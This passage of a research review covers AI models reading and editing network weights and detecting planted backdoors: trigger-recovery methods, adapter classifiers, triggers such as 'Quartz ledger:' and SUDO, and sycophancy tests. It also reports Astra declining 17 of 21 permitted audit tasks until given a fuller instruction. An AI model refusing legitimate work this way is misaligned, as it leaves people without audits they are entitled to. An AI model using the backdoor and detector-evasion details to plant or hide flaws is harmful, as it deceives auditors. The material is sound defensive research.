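Here v is the car's velocity, which stays between −0.07 and 0.07. Even at v = 0.003, h is 0.995, so the unit's output is almost always close to 1 or −1. Other weights then make the car push in the direction it is already moving, which is the textbook solution. Four of the five edits disconnected the original hidden units, and the fifth made the new signal so strong that the original units rarely mattered.

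Claude repaired a LunarLander policy in the same way, rebuilding a standard landing program from memory inside the network. Its best version landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes, compared with 80.3% for the program itself. Claude needed skill to write the program as weights without testing it, and it had to know how the task works. But someone could make the same edit to a network of random weights, so its success is almost no evidence of whether Claude understood the old ones. Astra's original repair may be better evidence, because it added a path that switches off once the car is over the ramp and lets the trained network drive.

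### Raising a maths score by changing the output

The most widely reported result was Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small language model tends to repeat itself when reasoning, and 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream and removed that direction from part of two MLP layers. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

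Kundu gave Claude the same model and a similar budget. Claude got a slightly larger gain from a completely different edit.

| Version | MATH-500 score | Answers that hit the token limit | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original study | 7.9% | 93.0% | – |
| Astra's edit, 50 batches | 48.1% | 33.1% | 131,072 |
| Unedited, Kundu | 6.7% | 93.3% | – |
| Claude's edit, 10 batches | 51.4% | 39.1% | 18.5 million |
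| Claude's edit, 25 batches | 55.2% | 28.8% | 8,192 |
| Claude's edit, 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% | 6,144 |
| Final norm × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 76.9% | 1,024 |
| Final norm × 0.68 only | 20.9% | 79.0% | 1,024 |

Claude's edit has two parts. One makes the model less likely to write "Wait", the word it kept using to restart its reasoning, and more likely to write the marker that ends the reasoning. The other multiplies the 1,024 weights of the final norm by 0.6. These weights scale the model's activations just before it scores the next token, so the change also multiplies every token's score by 0.6.

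This has much the same effect as changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Kundu ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, so the edit changes exp(z/0.6) to exp(z). If two tokens' scores differ by 3, the odds between them fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The model takes unlikely tokens more often and is less likely to get stuck in a loop. (The edit also makes an existing penalty on repeated tokens stronger, relative to the scores.)

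Kundu's control, which changes only the norm, reproduces about a third of the gain on MATH-500, about half on a set of easier maths problems, and nearly all on an instruction-following test. A user could get a similar effect without changing the weights. In an earlier run, the unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0. Goworek and colleagues also cite Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

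Neither edit improved the model's mathematical ability much, if at all. Every answer that Kundu's unedited model finished on MATH-500 was correct, so its score was low because it rarely finished. When he let Claude edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference that could be chance. Astra hadn't been able to improve that model either.

Claude found the fault by reading the model's answers. In each run, most answers in the first practice batch ended in repetition. Claude then needed to know which weights control the score of "Wait", which follows from the architecture. It considered removing an internal direction, as Astra had done, but concluded that its measurements did not separate looping from ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty.

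Two quite different edits fixed the same fault, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fault was where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about facts in GPT-J. Astra's account of a looping direction may still be correct, but it needs separate evidence, such as a correct prediction of which prompts will still loop after the edit. For an auditor, the improved score supports the claim that the edited model finishes more answers under the tested settings, but not a claim about how the original model works.

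Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested whether such abilities extend to other tasks. Their 42 tasks use networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The language models can analyse the weights with code, but the software monitors their arithmetic for attempts to run a network without permission. It also rotates or reorders the weights, so that remembered positions are useless. The score for each run is

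gain × e^(−2.23 · damage) × (1 − 0.1 · edit size) × (1 − 0.1 · computation used)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves or, in a reading task, the accuracy of the answer. Damage is the loss of other abilities. A loss of 10 percentage points on the damage test removes a fifth of the score.

On the reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. On repairs, Claude averaged 0.404, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571 on the nine of 13 tasks it attempted. For language models, no repair came close to one fitted by ordinary training. These scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged by the monitoring software count as zero until someone reviews them, and nobody had reviewed any. A high reading score can also include good guesses. Some tasks ask which environment a network came from, and familiar environments remain likely answers even when the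 weights are scrambled.

In another group of tasks, the language models had to judge whether a requested edit was possible. Some of the examined models had the skill but something blocked it, as with Qwen's maths, and others had never learned it. The three Claude models did no better than random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. An auditor would want to make this distinction because a dangerous ability that is only blocked might come back after a small edit.

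### Native reading, compiled programs or ordinary interpretability

Takehi and colleagues described Astra as reading and writing weights "natively". The shuffled-weight tests partly support this, since Astra and Claude extracted information from thousands of printed numbers without tools. But "natively" suggests a general ability to see what a network computes, and the evidence for that is weak. Most of what Astra read in the game networks was in the first layer. In Ahmed's tests, Claude reported that it had looked closely at the outer layers and only sampled the middle ones. The experiments on language models also relied on code, as Honnibal objected.

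Goworek and colleagues, like Andreas Maier, argue for a narrower account, in which a model that writes a network first works out a program and then translates it into weights. The history of the ability supports this. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Newer models closed much of that gap, and the Breakout network that two of them turned back into code was one of Astra's own. Most of the edits and networks that Kundu examined were also known solutions expressed as weights. When models read weights, on this account, they recognise simple patterns and fill in the meaning from familiar benchmarks, which is what Kundu and Ahmed found.

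In a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offered a third description, calling Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". His description fits the work on text models best. In all 15 of Kundu's runs, Claude multiplied attention matrices using the method Elhage and colleagues had introduced, without any hint from the prompt, and its results agreed with measurements on the running model. Goedecke objects that models aren't superhuman at this, which is compatible with Nanda's view. A model that does competent routine analysis could still save an auditor a great deal of time, and other people can check its matrix products.

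Nanda's description and the narrower account together explain the results better than native reading does. Claude was reliable when its answer was a calculation on the weights, such as which inputs have the largest weights or which head copies text, but unreliable when it had to say what a network had learned from its data. For now, an auditor could use the calculations as evidence after checking them, but should treat the labels and explanations that accompany them as hypotheses.

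Ahmed suggests a more direct test of whether a model can follow a whole network. The experimenter would give the model the weights and one specific input, and ask for the exact outputs. The model couldn't answer by recognising a benchmark. Judging by the *Weight Oracles* experiment, though, the task may be hard for a general-purpose model without a calculator. Ahmed also proposes giving the model Python, to see whether it fails on unfamiliar networks because the arithmetic is too long or because it can't identify what to look for.

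## Tests for planted flaws using weights alone

Knowing which game a network plays doesn't tell an auditor whether anything is wrong with it. To mimic an audit more closely, researchers plant a flaw, such as a backdoor, in a model and give the weights to a reader that isn't allowed to run it. They already know the right answer, and if they include clean models, they can also count false alarms.

Readers can succeed to different degrees. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities correctly, but the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes it agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. A reader flags the model if it reports that something is probably wrong, locates the flaw if it finds the phrase or the weights that respond to it, and describes the behaviour if it reports that the model starts agreeing with wrong answers. A flag may be enough reason to reject a file from an unknown source,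 but a developer who disputes the finding will want to know what the model does wrong and when.

### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

A straightforward way to detect backdoored models is to train a classifier on the weights of many models already known to be clean or backdoored. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) do this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. From all the parameters, they select the 1,000 that individually best separate the two groups, then fit a weighted sum of them in which a high total indicates a backdoor. They had between 120 and 288 labelled models for each task, mostly from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors.

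Huster and colleagues report that backdoors can often be detected from weights alone, but it isn't clear why. In one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights separated backdoored models from clean ones no better than guessing, although one might expect backdoored models to have larger weights because a small trigger must have a strong effect. A detector that used the size of each weight matrix separately reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes did contain some information.

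The arbitrary order of hidden units also affects how well the classifier works. When all the models come from one original, each position in the file plays roughly the same role in every model, and subtracting the original's weights makes the classifier more reliable. If the models instead start from different random weights, the basic classifier may do little better than chance. Sorting the values within each matrix then helps greatly, even though it discards most of the information about which units the weights connect.

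Adapters are easier to compare because they are small and belong to a known base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. (LoRA is the most common type of adapter.) Four of the five come from a singular value decomposition of the adapter's change to the matrix, and one of these is the share of the strongest part:

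share = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + … + σr)

If the strengths are 6, 1 and 1, the largest one's share of the total is 0.75. If they are 3, 3 and 2, it is 0.375. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to have a high share, because a rule such as "if the trigger appears, write HACKED" is simple enough to fit mostly into one direction. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. None of the classifiers made a mistake.

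They also measured how well each of the five statistics works alone, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 8 and 3 and two clean ones score 5 and 1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

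The overall size of the change was a poor clue, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, and the best clue differed between the three language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, reports perfect separation using simple measures of size. The signs of a backdoor therefore seem to depend on the base model and the adapters' training, so a classifier that works on one collection of adapters may fail on another.

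The perfect score also came from a fairly easy test. The backdoored adapters in the training and test sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean adapters in both sets came from the same datasets. *Z-PEFT* (2026), by Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, trains one detector on a mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types. It reports nearly perfect separation on familiar kinds of adapter and "strong generalization" to unfamiliar ones. *Weight Oracles*, however, cites *Z-PEFT* as evidence that success on familiar attacks doesn't carry over to new ones.

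Weight-based tests may also work less well on larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an adapter detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. According to Khilar, the TrojAI programme's final report found that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones.

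### A reader trained on harmless anomalies

An auditor can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has seen yet. *Weight Oracles* therefore trains its 3-billion-parameter language model to recognise unusual weights in general. The weights again come from one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each.

The reader receives the weights in the format the language model uses internally for words, rather than as printed text. A small trained layer converts each row of a weight matrix, which contains 8 or 16 numbers, into the 2,048 numbers this format requires. The system then adds a tag that identifies the matrix the row came from. A question in English, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", follows the last row.

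The researchers trained the reader on about 4,400 small transformers, most of them with a harmless anomaly, such as enlarged attention weights, added noise or neurons set to zero. None had a backdoor, but some had a "dominant token", which pushes the model towards one answer wherever it appears. The researchers acknowledge that this is quite close to a backdoor, so recognising real backdoors required less generalisation than the description "harmless anomalies only" suggests.

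To check a model for backdoors, the reader answers 13 questions, and each answer adds or subtracts points depending on how suspicious it is. A typical clean model scored −55.5 and an obviously backdoored one scored +93.5. The backdoored model that was hardest to detect scored −56.5, so it looked slightly cleaner than the typical clean one.

The reader's AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token of the input, and 0.81 in a second test with four kinds of backdoor. The table shows the second test's results for each kind, along with two simple statistics for comparison.

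| Kind of backdoor | Total size of the weights | Statistic on attention weights | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger comes first | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trigger comes first, designed to resist detectors | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger comes last | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger comes first, weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic works well when the model has to carry information about the trigger from the first position to the last, because this enlarges certain attention weights. It is nearly useless when the trigger comes last and the model can mostly bypass attention. The trained reader is slightly behind the attention statistic on plain first-position triggers, but well ahead of both statistics on the last two kinds. It doesn't fail badly on any of the four kinds, which is valuable to an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect.

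These differences are uncertain, though. If the second test used 50 backdoored models, like the main test set, it had only about a dozen of each kind, and a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. The attention statistic scored 0.927 on first-position triggers here but only 0.752 in the separate test that used only those triggers. The researchers also did not check whether a much smaller classifier, trained on the same anomalies, would do as well as a language model.

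### What a flag is worth

How many flagged models are backdoored depends on the flagging threshold and on how common backdoors are, so an auditor can't determine it from the AUROC alone. At one threshold, the *Weight Oracles* reader caught 94% of backdoored models and also flagged 20% of clean ones. These figures are for first-position triggers, the easiest kind.

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models and one in 100 has a backdoor.

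| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,074 | 7,926 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models are backdoored, or about 4.5%. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.08%. It still doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, especially since some backdoors are undetectable in theory. The reader could help an auditor choose which fifth of the models to examine more closely, provided the auditor has a better test for them.

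For at least half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1%. Showing that takes many clean models, because even with no false alarms on 400 of them, the 95% interval for the rate would still reach almost 1%. The adapter classifiers each had 50 clean test adapters, so their perfect results are consistent with false-alarm rates of up to about 7%. At 7%, only about one in eight flagged adapters would be backdoored.

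### Recovering the trigger

Khilar's method locates part of the trigger. The auditor needs the suspect model, the model it came from, and at least six ordinary fine-tuned versions of that original model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a token, the weights that read this token in early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, the method calculates

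change(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

ΔW is the weight difference, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. Getting x(k) requires running the original model, but not the suspect one.

Ranking tokens by this number is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each change is compared with the clean models:

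z(k) = (change(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose "capital" has a change of 9, and its average change in clean models is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a change of only 5, but a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. The method returns the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest z in any scanned layer. For a model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model still had to answer honestly, so the method couldn't succeed by finding just any unusual opening phrase.

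Khilar wrote down the procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the procedure's single answer was part of the trigger. This is a strong result for a method that needs no examples of backdoors, but the 14 models shared only six different triggers. All of them also learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples, and none had more than about 360 million parameters.

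The method returns a trigger, but the auditor still has to run the model to learn what the trigger makes it do. The method also doesn't identify the weights responsible for the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. The result is evidence that training treated a token specially, and the auditor has to test separately whether the backdoor works.

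Khilar also used the highest z to flag models. At first this gave false alarms on two of six clean models, because their developer had trained them with a lower learning rate, which shrinks every weight change. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, but six clean models are far too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

One failure remains unfixed. The method scans only layers 0 to 8, so it can miss a trigger whose traces lie deeper. Scanning more layers doesn't solve this, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models and can outweigh the informative ones. In one model, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but not when the scan covered layers 0 to 20. To correct for this, Khilar divided each layer's scores by the highest score a clean model produces there, but recovery of ordinary triggers fell from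 eight of eight to three of eight. The layers with the highest scores in clean models were also the ones where the trigger was most visible, so the correction also removed much of the signal.

As with other detectors, an attacker who knows how the method works can evade it.

### A model that describes its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) get nearly the opposite result in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, where a model describes its hidden behaviour but can't name the trigger. They made 4,760 adapters, each giving a language model a hidden interest in one topic. For example, one model mentions basketball in its answers only if the prompt begins with "Your SEP code is 432".

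The researchers then trained one additional adapter on 4,660 of these cases. A model that carries both its own adapter and this one should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" With this method, called Diff Interpretation Tuning, the auditor doesn't need the trigger. It isn't weight reading in the strict sense, because the suspect model has to run, and Goel and colleagues don't know whether the additional adapter responds to the weights or to the activations they produce.

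A language model graded the answers for the remaining 100 cases from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the method averaged 4.76. Asking the same question without the additional adapter scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used as a trigger in training. But all 100 test models had a hidden topic, so this test can't show what the method would output for a model without one.

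The method also works only for the kind of change it was trained on. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on news stories and asked for the headline behind the stories. An adapter trained on headlines scored 4.22, while the one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to expect, but real fine-tuning often changes several things at once.

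When the researchers trained the method to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it failed in all 100 cases for each of five base models. Random guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. They suggest that a model may be able to recognise a trigger without being able to state it, much as a website can check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it. Stating the topic may be easier because the model only has to produce a form of the hidden behaviour. They call this explanation partly speculative. Khilar found that some triggers leave readable traces in the weights, but that method ignores digits, so it couldn't have returned these codes either.

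### Choosing the flawed file from a pair

General-purpose language models can try such tests without special training. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the printed weights of two models or two adapters, told it that one was poisoned or malicious, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but couldn't run code.

| What Astra compared | The flaw | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained models with 190 million parameters | Poisoned examples throughout training | 10 of 10 |
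| A model of the same size and a copy with further training | Poisoned examples only in the further training | 7 of 10 |
| Two adapters for a model with 0.8 billion parameters | One makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Two adapters for the same model | One has a backdoor that inserts malicious links or refuses to help | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings |

Someone guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so Goworek and colleagues don't count the second result as good evidence. Someone guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right about 1% of the time. But the researchers used only two malicious and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have found an accidental difference between those four files. Its explanations focused on which layers had changed most, and it never worked out what the malicious adapters do.

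Astra's explanation was wrong even when its result was perfect. It noticed that some rare special tokens had trained weights in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one, and it concluded that those tokens were the trigger. The real trigger was the SUDO keyword. The gibberish it sets off includes tokens from the whole vocabulary, which probably explains why the rare tokens had trained weights. Astra mostly concluded that the model with further training had learned to stop writing early, which was also wrong. No run in any of these tests identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

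The format of the test also makes the results look more useful than they are. An auditor usually has one file and doesn't know whether it is flawed. Astra always had two files to compare and knew that exactly one was flawed, so it couldn't raise a false alarm about a pair of clean models. A score of 10 out of 10 on this test doesn't show that Astra could judge a single model.

### Radiotherapy networks and a written protocol

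*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) sets a task closer to a real audit, because the reader judges one network at a time and some of the networks are healthy. Each network routes requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans to either automated planning or a physicist. Under a written protocol, a request goes to a physicist if any of four rules applies. One rule applies when the plan would give part of the jawbone more radiation than its limit allows. The main networks have eight named inputs and 433 parameters.

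The researchers planted most of the flaws by making the training data misleading. If every training request that breaks the jawbone rule also breaks the rule on maximum dose, a network can ignore the jawbone rule and still decide every training request correctly. A network that does this will approve a request that breaks only the jawbone rule. Tests drawn from the same data wouldn't reveal the problem.

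Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the network's weights, with no tools. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, identify the conditions where it didn't, and correct the network by changing as few weights as possible. The researchers then checked its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Networks | Named by Claude | Found by a simple statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
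| One of the four rules ignored | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Spinal-cord threshold wrong by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden trigger: a missing structure and a tumour-target volume in a narrow range | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Claude named 16 of the 18 flaws (89%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 97%). It also described the wrong decisions the flaws caused, which the readers of language models mostly couldn't do. Each input here has a stated meaning and the protocol defines correct behaviour, so Claude could look for violations of four specific rules instead of anything suspicious.

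It did use the weights. Without them, it guessed in all three attempts that the jawbone rule was the most likely problem, and it expected the network to reject acceptable requests, when the network actually accepted requests it should have rejected. With the weights, it correctly named the ignored rule in all nine networks that ignored one of the other three. For the spinal-cord flaw, it calculated from the weights and biases where individual units switch on, and found that the network reacted only at a dose about 3 gray too high.

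However, much simpler methods found the same 15 flaws. If a network ignores a rule, the first-layer weights on that rule's inputs are usually small, and a script can find the smallest weights. Another short calculation finds the late switching point. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, while Claude had to work out what to look for. All 15 flaws were visible in single units, so finding them doesn't show that Claude can follow a computation spread over many units.

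The hidden triggers were harder to find. Of the three networks that had one, Claude found the trigger in one, declared another correct, and reported a nonexistent jawbone flaw in the third. Its attempted repair of the third network changed one number, which left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong.

When Claude had named the right flaw, its repair always removed the flaw. The repairs changed a median of three parameters, and 14 of the 16 introduced no new errors. But some contained weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use to run networks quickly. In that format, most of the networks with such large weights sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. An auditor therefore has to test a repaired network in the format it will run in.

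Naming one flaw doesn't show that a reader has checked for others. Four earlier practice networks ignored the jawbone rule, and Claude found this in all of them. The same networks also approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Nobody had planted this second flaw, and Claude didn't report it.

Claude had the most trouble recognising healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two within the time and length limits. When the researchers demanded an answer about two others after time had run out, it tentatively cleared one and raised a false alarm on the other. It never reached a verdict on the last. Software that screens Claude's replies for dangerous content interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, so the result may understate Claude's ability. Still, a reader must check everything before clearing a network, whereas one broken rule is enough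 to report a flaw. Most networks submitted for approval are probably closer to healthy than to these planted failures, so slow or uncertain clearances would be a serious problem.

A much faster method also worked for these networks. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the protocol as code and compared its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 requests. The comparison took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks in the main test and separated every flawed network, including those with hidden triggers, from every healthy one.

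## Audits compared with and without access to the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can almost always run the model as well, so an experiment to measure what the weights add has to compare that auditor with one who sees only the model's outputs, and keep everything else the same. Liu and Yang made this comparison in November 2026 with small networks that predict death after bleeding around the brain.

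### Clinical networks under three kinds of access

Liu and Yang simulated groups of 20,000 patients, so they knew the true relationships in the data. Each patient had ten clinical features, such as age, sex and high blood pressure. Most networks also received ten laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that Astra couldn't guess their effects from medical knowledge. In some groups, the researchers planted the interaction described earlier, where risk rises only if two laboratory values are both high. In others they planted a threshold, which added 0.9·max(0, l3 − 6) to the log-odds of death, where l3 is the third laboratory value. This term is zero until l3 passes 6, and reaches 2.7 when l3 is 9. Some groups had one of these relationships at half strength, and some had neither.

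The researchers trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights on these patients. They then asked Astra to explain each network and write a simpler model that imitates it. They counted a relationship as recovered if the simpler model contained it with the right sign and at least half of its strength in the network.

With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. It succeeded in five of six runs on networks with 1,217 weights and four of six on those with 3,457, where its estimates also varied widely. The table shows the relationship's strength in Astra's model divided by the relationship's strength in the network, so 1 is a perfect answer.

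| Weights | Planted relationship | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,457 | Threshold | 0.52–1.43 | 1.02–1.03 | 1.03–1.07 |
| 3,457 | Interaction | 0.00–2.39 | 0.97–1.03 | 1.02–1.10 |
| 38,401 | Threshold | – | 1.00–1.02 | 1.02–1.04 |
| 38,401 | Interaction | – | 0.98–1.08 | 0.97 |

In the failed runs without tools, Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out the network's slope for one average patient and assumed that the slope was the same everywhere. That assumption misrepresents the planted interaction. When both laboratory values are 5, the interaction term is 0.4 and rises by 0.4 per unit of either value. Extending that slope to 8 and 8 gives 2.8, but the real term is about 1.59. Extending the slope also removes the interaction, because each value then adds the same amount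 whatever the other one is.

On the smallest networks, Astra seemed to base its estimates on the function the weights compute. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of them without changing the networks' outputs. Astra's estimates barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other.

With a calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, usually in under 15 minutes. In 12 of those runs it could only request predictions, and it did just as well. When the calculator held the weights, it also had the prediction function, so Astra could have ignored the weights.

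Accurate reading didn't guarantee useful findings. Under the researchers' rule, Astra raised no false alarms on networks without a planted relationship. With the calculator, though, it still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were real irregularities in the networks, mostly small ones left over from training. Three networks trained on resamples of the same patients shared interactions that the simulation didn't contain, so an auditor can't confirm a medical effect by finding it in several such networks.

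### A group whose deaths went unrecorded

Liu and Yang also planted a flaw that a hospital might face. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded because patients have gone home to die. A network with 209 weights learned the error and put these women's log-odds of death 1.60 lower than a network trained on correct labels did, so a woman with a 50% risk would appear to have a risk of about 17%.

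Astra had to list groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics. The researchers scored the overlap between its group and the true one as the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of at least 0.5 counted as finding the group, provided Astra also got the direction of the error and at least half its size right.

| Auditor | Group found | Best overlap in each run | False alarms on the unbiased network |
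|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, weights in the prompt, default instruction | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, weights in the prompt, longer instruction | 2 of 3 | 0.01–0.53 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 0.99–1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Script, exhaustive search | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| Script, regression tree | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0 of 1 |

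In the first row, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when given only the default instruction, "Answer the user's request". One reason it gave was that nobody can call a group's risk distorted without a reference for what the risk should be. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who needs an audit. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling Astra that there was no one to ask, and that it should choose the most defensible option for anything left open, name it and continue. With the same prompts, it declined none of 24 tasks. Someone who tested only the default instruction could easily have concluded that Astra could not audit the network.

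The longer instruction didn't always produce sensible answers. When the researchers asked Astra to raise one group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged, it added 0.8 for every patient. A network whose output changes smoothly with age can't jump at exactly 65. Adding 0.8 everywhere keeps the largest error for any patient as small as possible, but it also makes the predictions wrong for nearly everyone.

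The successful script tried every combination of up to three yes/no conditions with an optional age limit. It took less than a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Two other GPT-6 models with a calculator made the same mistake, and a third missed the group. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because the researchers designed its search knowing what kind of group they had planted. The script also used an artificial population that Astra had devised. Astra's advantage was that it designed its own search.

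Repair is the only one of these tasks that requires the weights, and Astra was worst at it. Astra raised the group's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49 with a calculator, but also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. A scripted edit took 0.2 seconds and did slightly better on both measures.

### Why predictions were enough

These networks are well suited to black-box testing. Twenty inputs form only 190 pairs, so an auditor could test every pair on a 10 × 10 grid with 19,000 predictions, which a computer can produce almost instantly. The networks are also smooth, meaning similar patients get similar predictions, so the grid would miss little. The planted flaws were also broad, since both laboratory values in the interaction are above 5 for a quarter of patients and the biased group includes one patient in 25.

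A backdoor can respond to a far smaller share of inputs. The twenty-input unit described at the beginning responds to about one possible input in a million, and a language model has vastly more possible inputs. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the small number of inputs and the smoothness may have made the task easier. Their result supports auditing small clinical models without the weights, but it is little evidence about rare triggers in large models.

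The number of permitted queries also matters. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude a black-box version of their radiotherapy task, with no calculator and at most 150 test requests. They report that black-box testing found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold faster than weight reading did, although Liu and Yang describe the black-box results as worse. The hidden trigger in the radiotherapy task applies only when a structure is missing and the tumour-target volume falls within a 4-cubic-centimetre band of a 320-cubic-centimetre range. About 80 requests with evenly spaced volumes would be enough to hit it, but the tester would have to know to vary the volume while keeping a structure missing.

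Some flaws aren't in the weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Astra again has a calculator that returns predictions, and the calculator adds the planted flaw to a clean model's output. Even an auditor who could read the clean model's file perfectly would not find the flaw there.

### Sycophancy in weights and in attention patterns

The sycophancy experiments compared reading a language model's weights with watching it run. Kundu reports that in the original study, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, from weights alone. It failed even though auditors might be expected to gain more from the weights of a language model, since they can't test one on a grid of inputs. When Astra could also see attention patterns, which show the earlier tokens each attention head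 focuses on, it was right for all three pairs of models.

Kundu made three pairs of models of his own. He fine-tuned both models in a pair on the same quiz questions, each of which included a hesitant suggestion from the user. One model learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude examined the weights using Python, without running either model, and identified the sycophantic one in all six attempts.

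Claude multiplied matrices to find out what each attention head copies. In one model, heads in the later layers copied answer labels such as "A" or "3" much more strongly, which a model must do to repeat a suggested answer. For this calculation, Claude needed the embedding, the matrix that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. Kundu had supplied the embedding and the vocabulary. It isn't clear whether Astra had the same help, so the difference in results doesn't show that Claude reads weights better than Astra.

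The score of six out of six is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two attempts on each pair weren't independent. Claude named the same head both times, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. Many of the training questions had labelled answers, which probably made the copying unusually easy to see. A model that flatters users in free conversation might not show this pattern.

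Claude was also right in all six attempts with attention patterns, and its average confidence rose from 72% to 87%. The larger difference was in locating the behaviour. Kundu checked each head that Claude named on 200 new prompts, to see whether it attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. All six answers based on attention patterns passed, and all six based on weights failed. These failures don't refute the answers based on weights, which were about what a head copies, not where it attends, but Kundu didn't test them in any other way.

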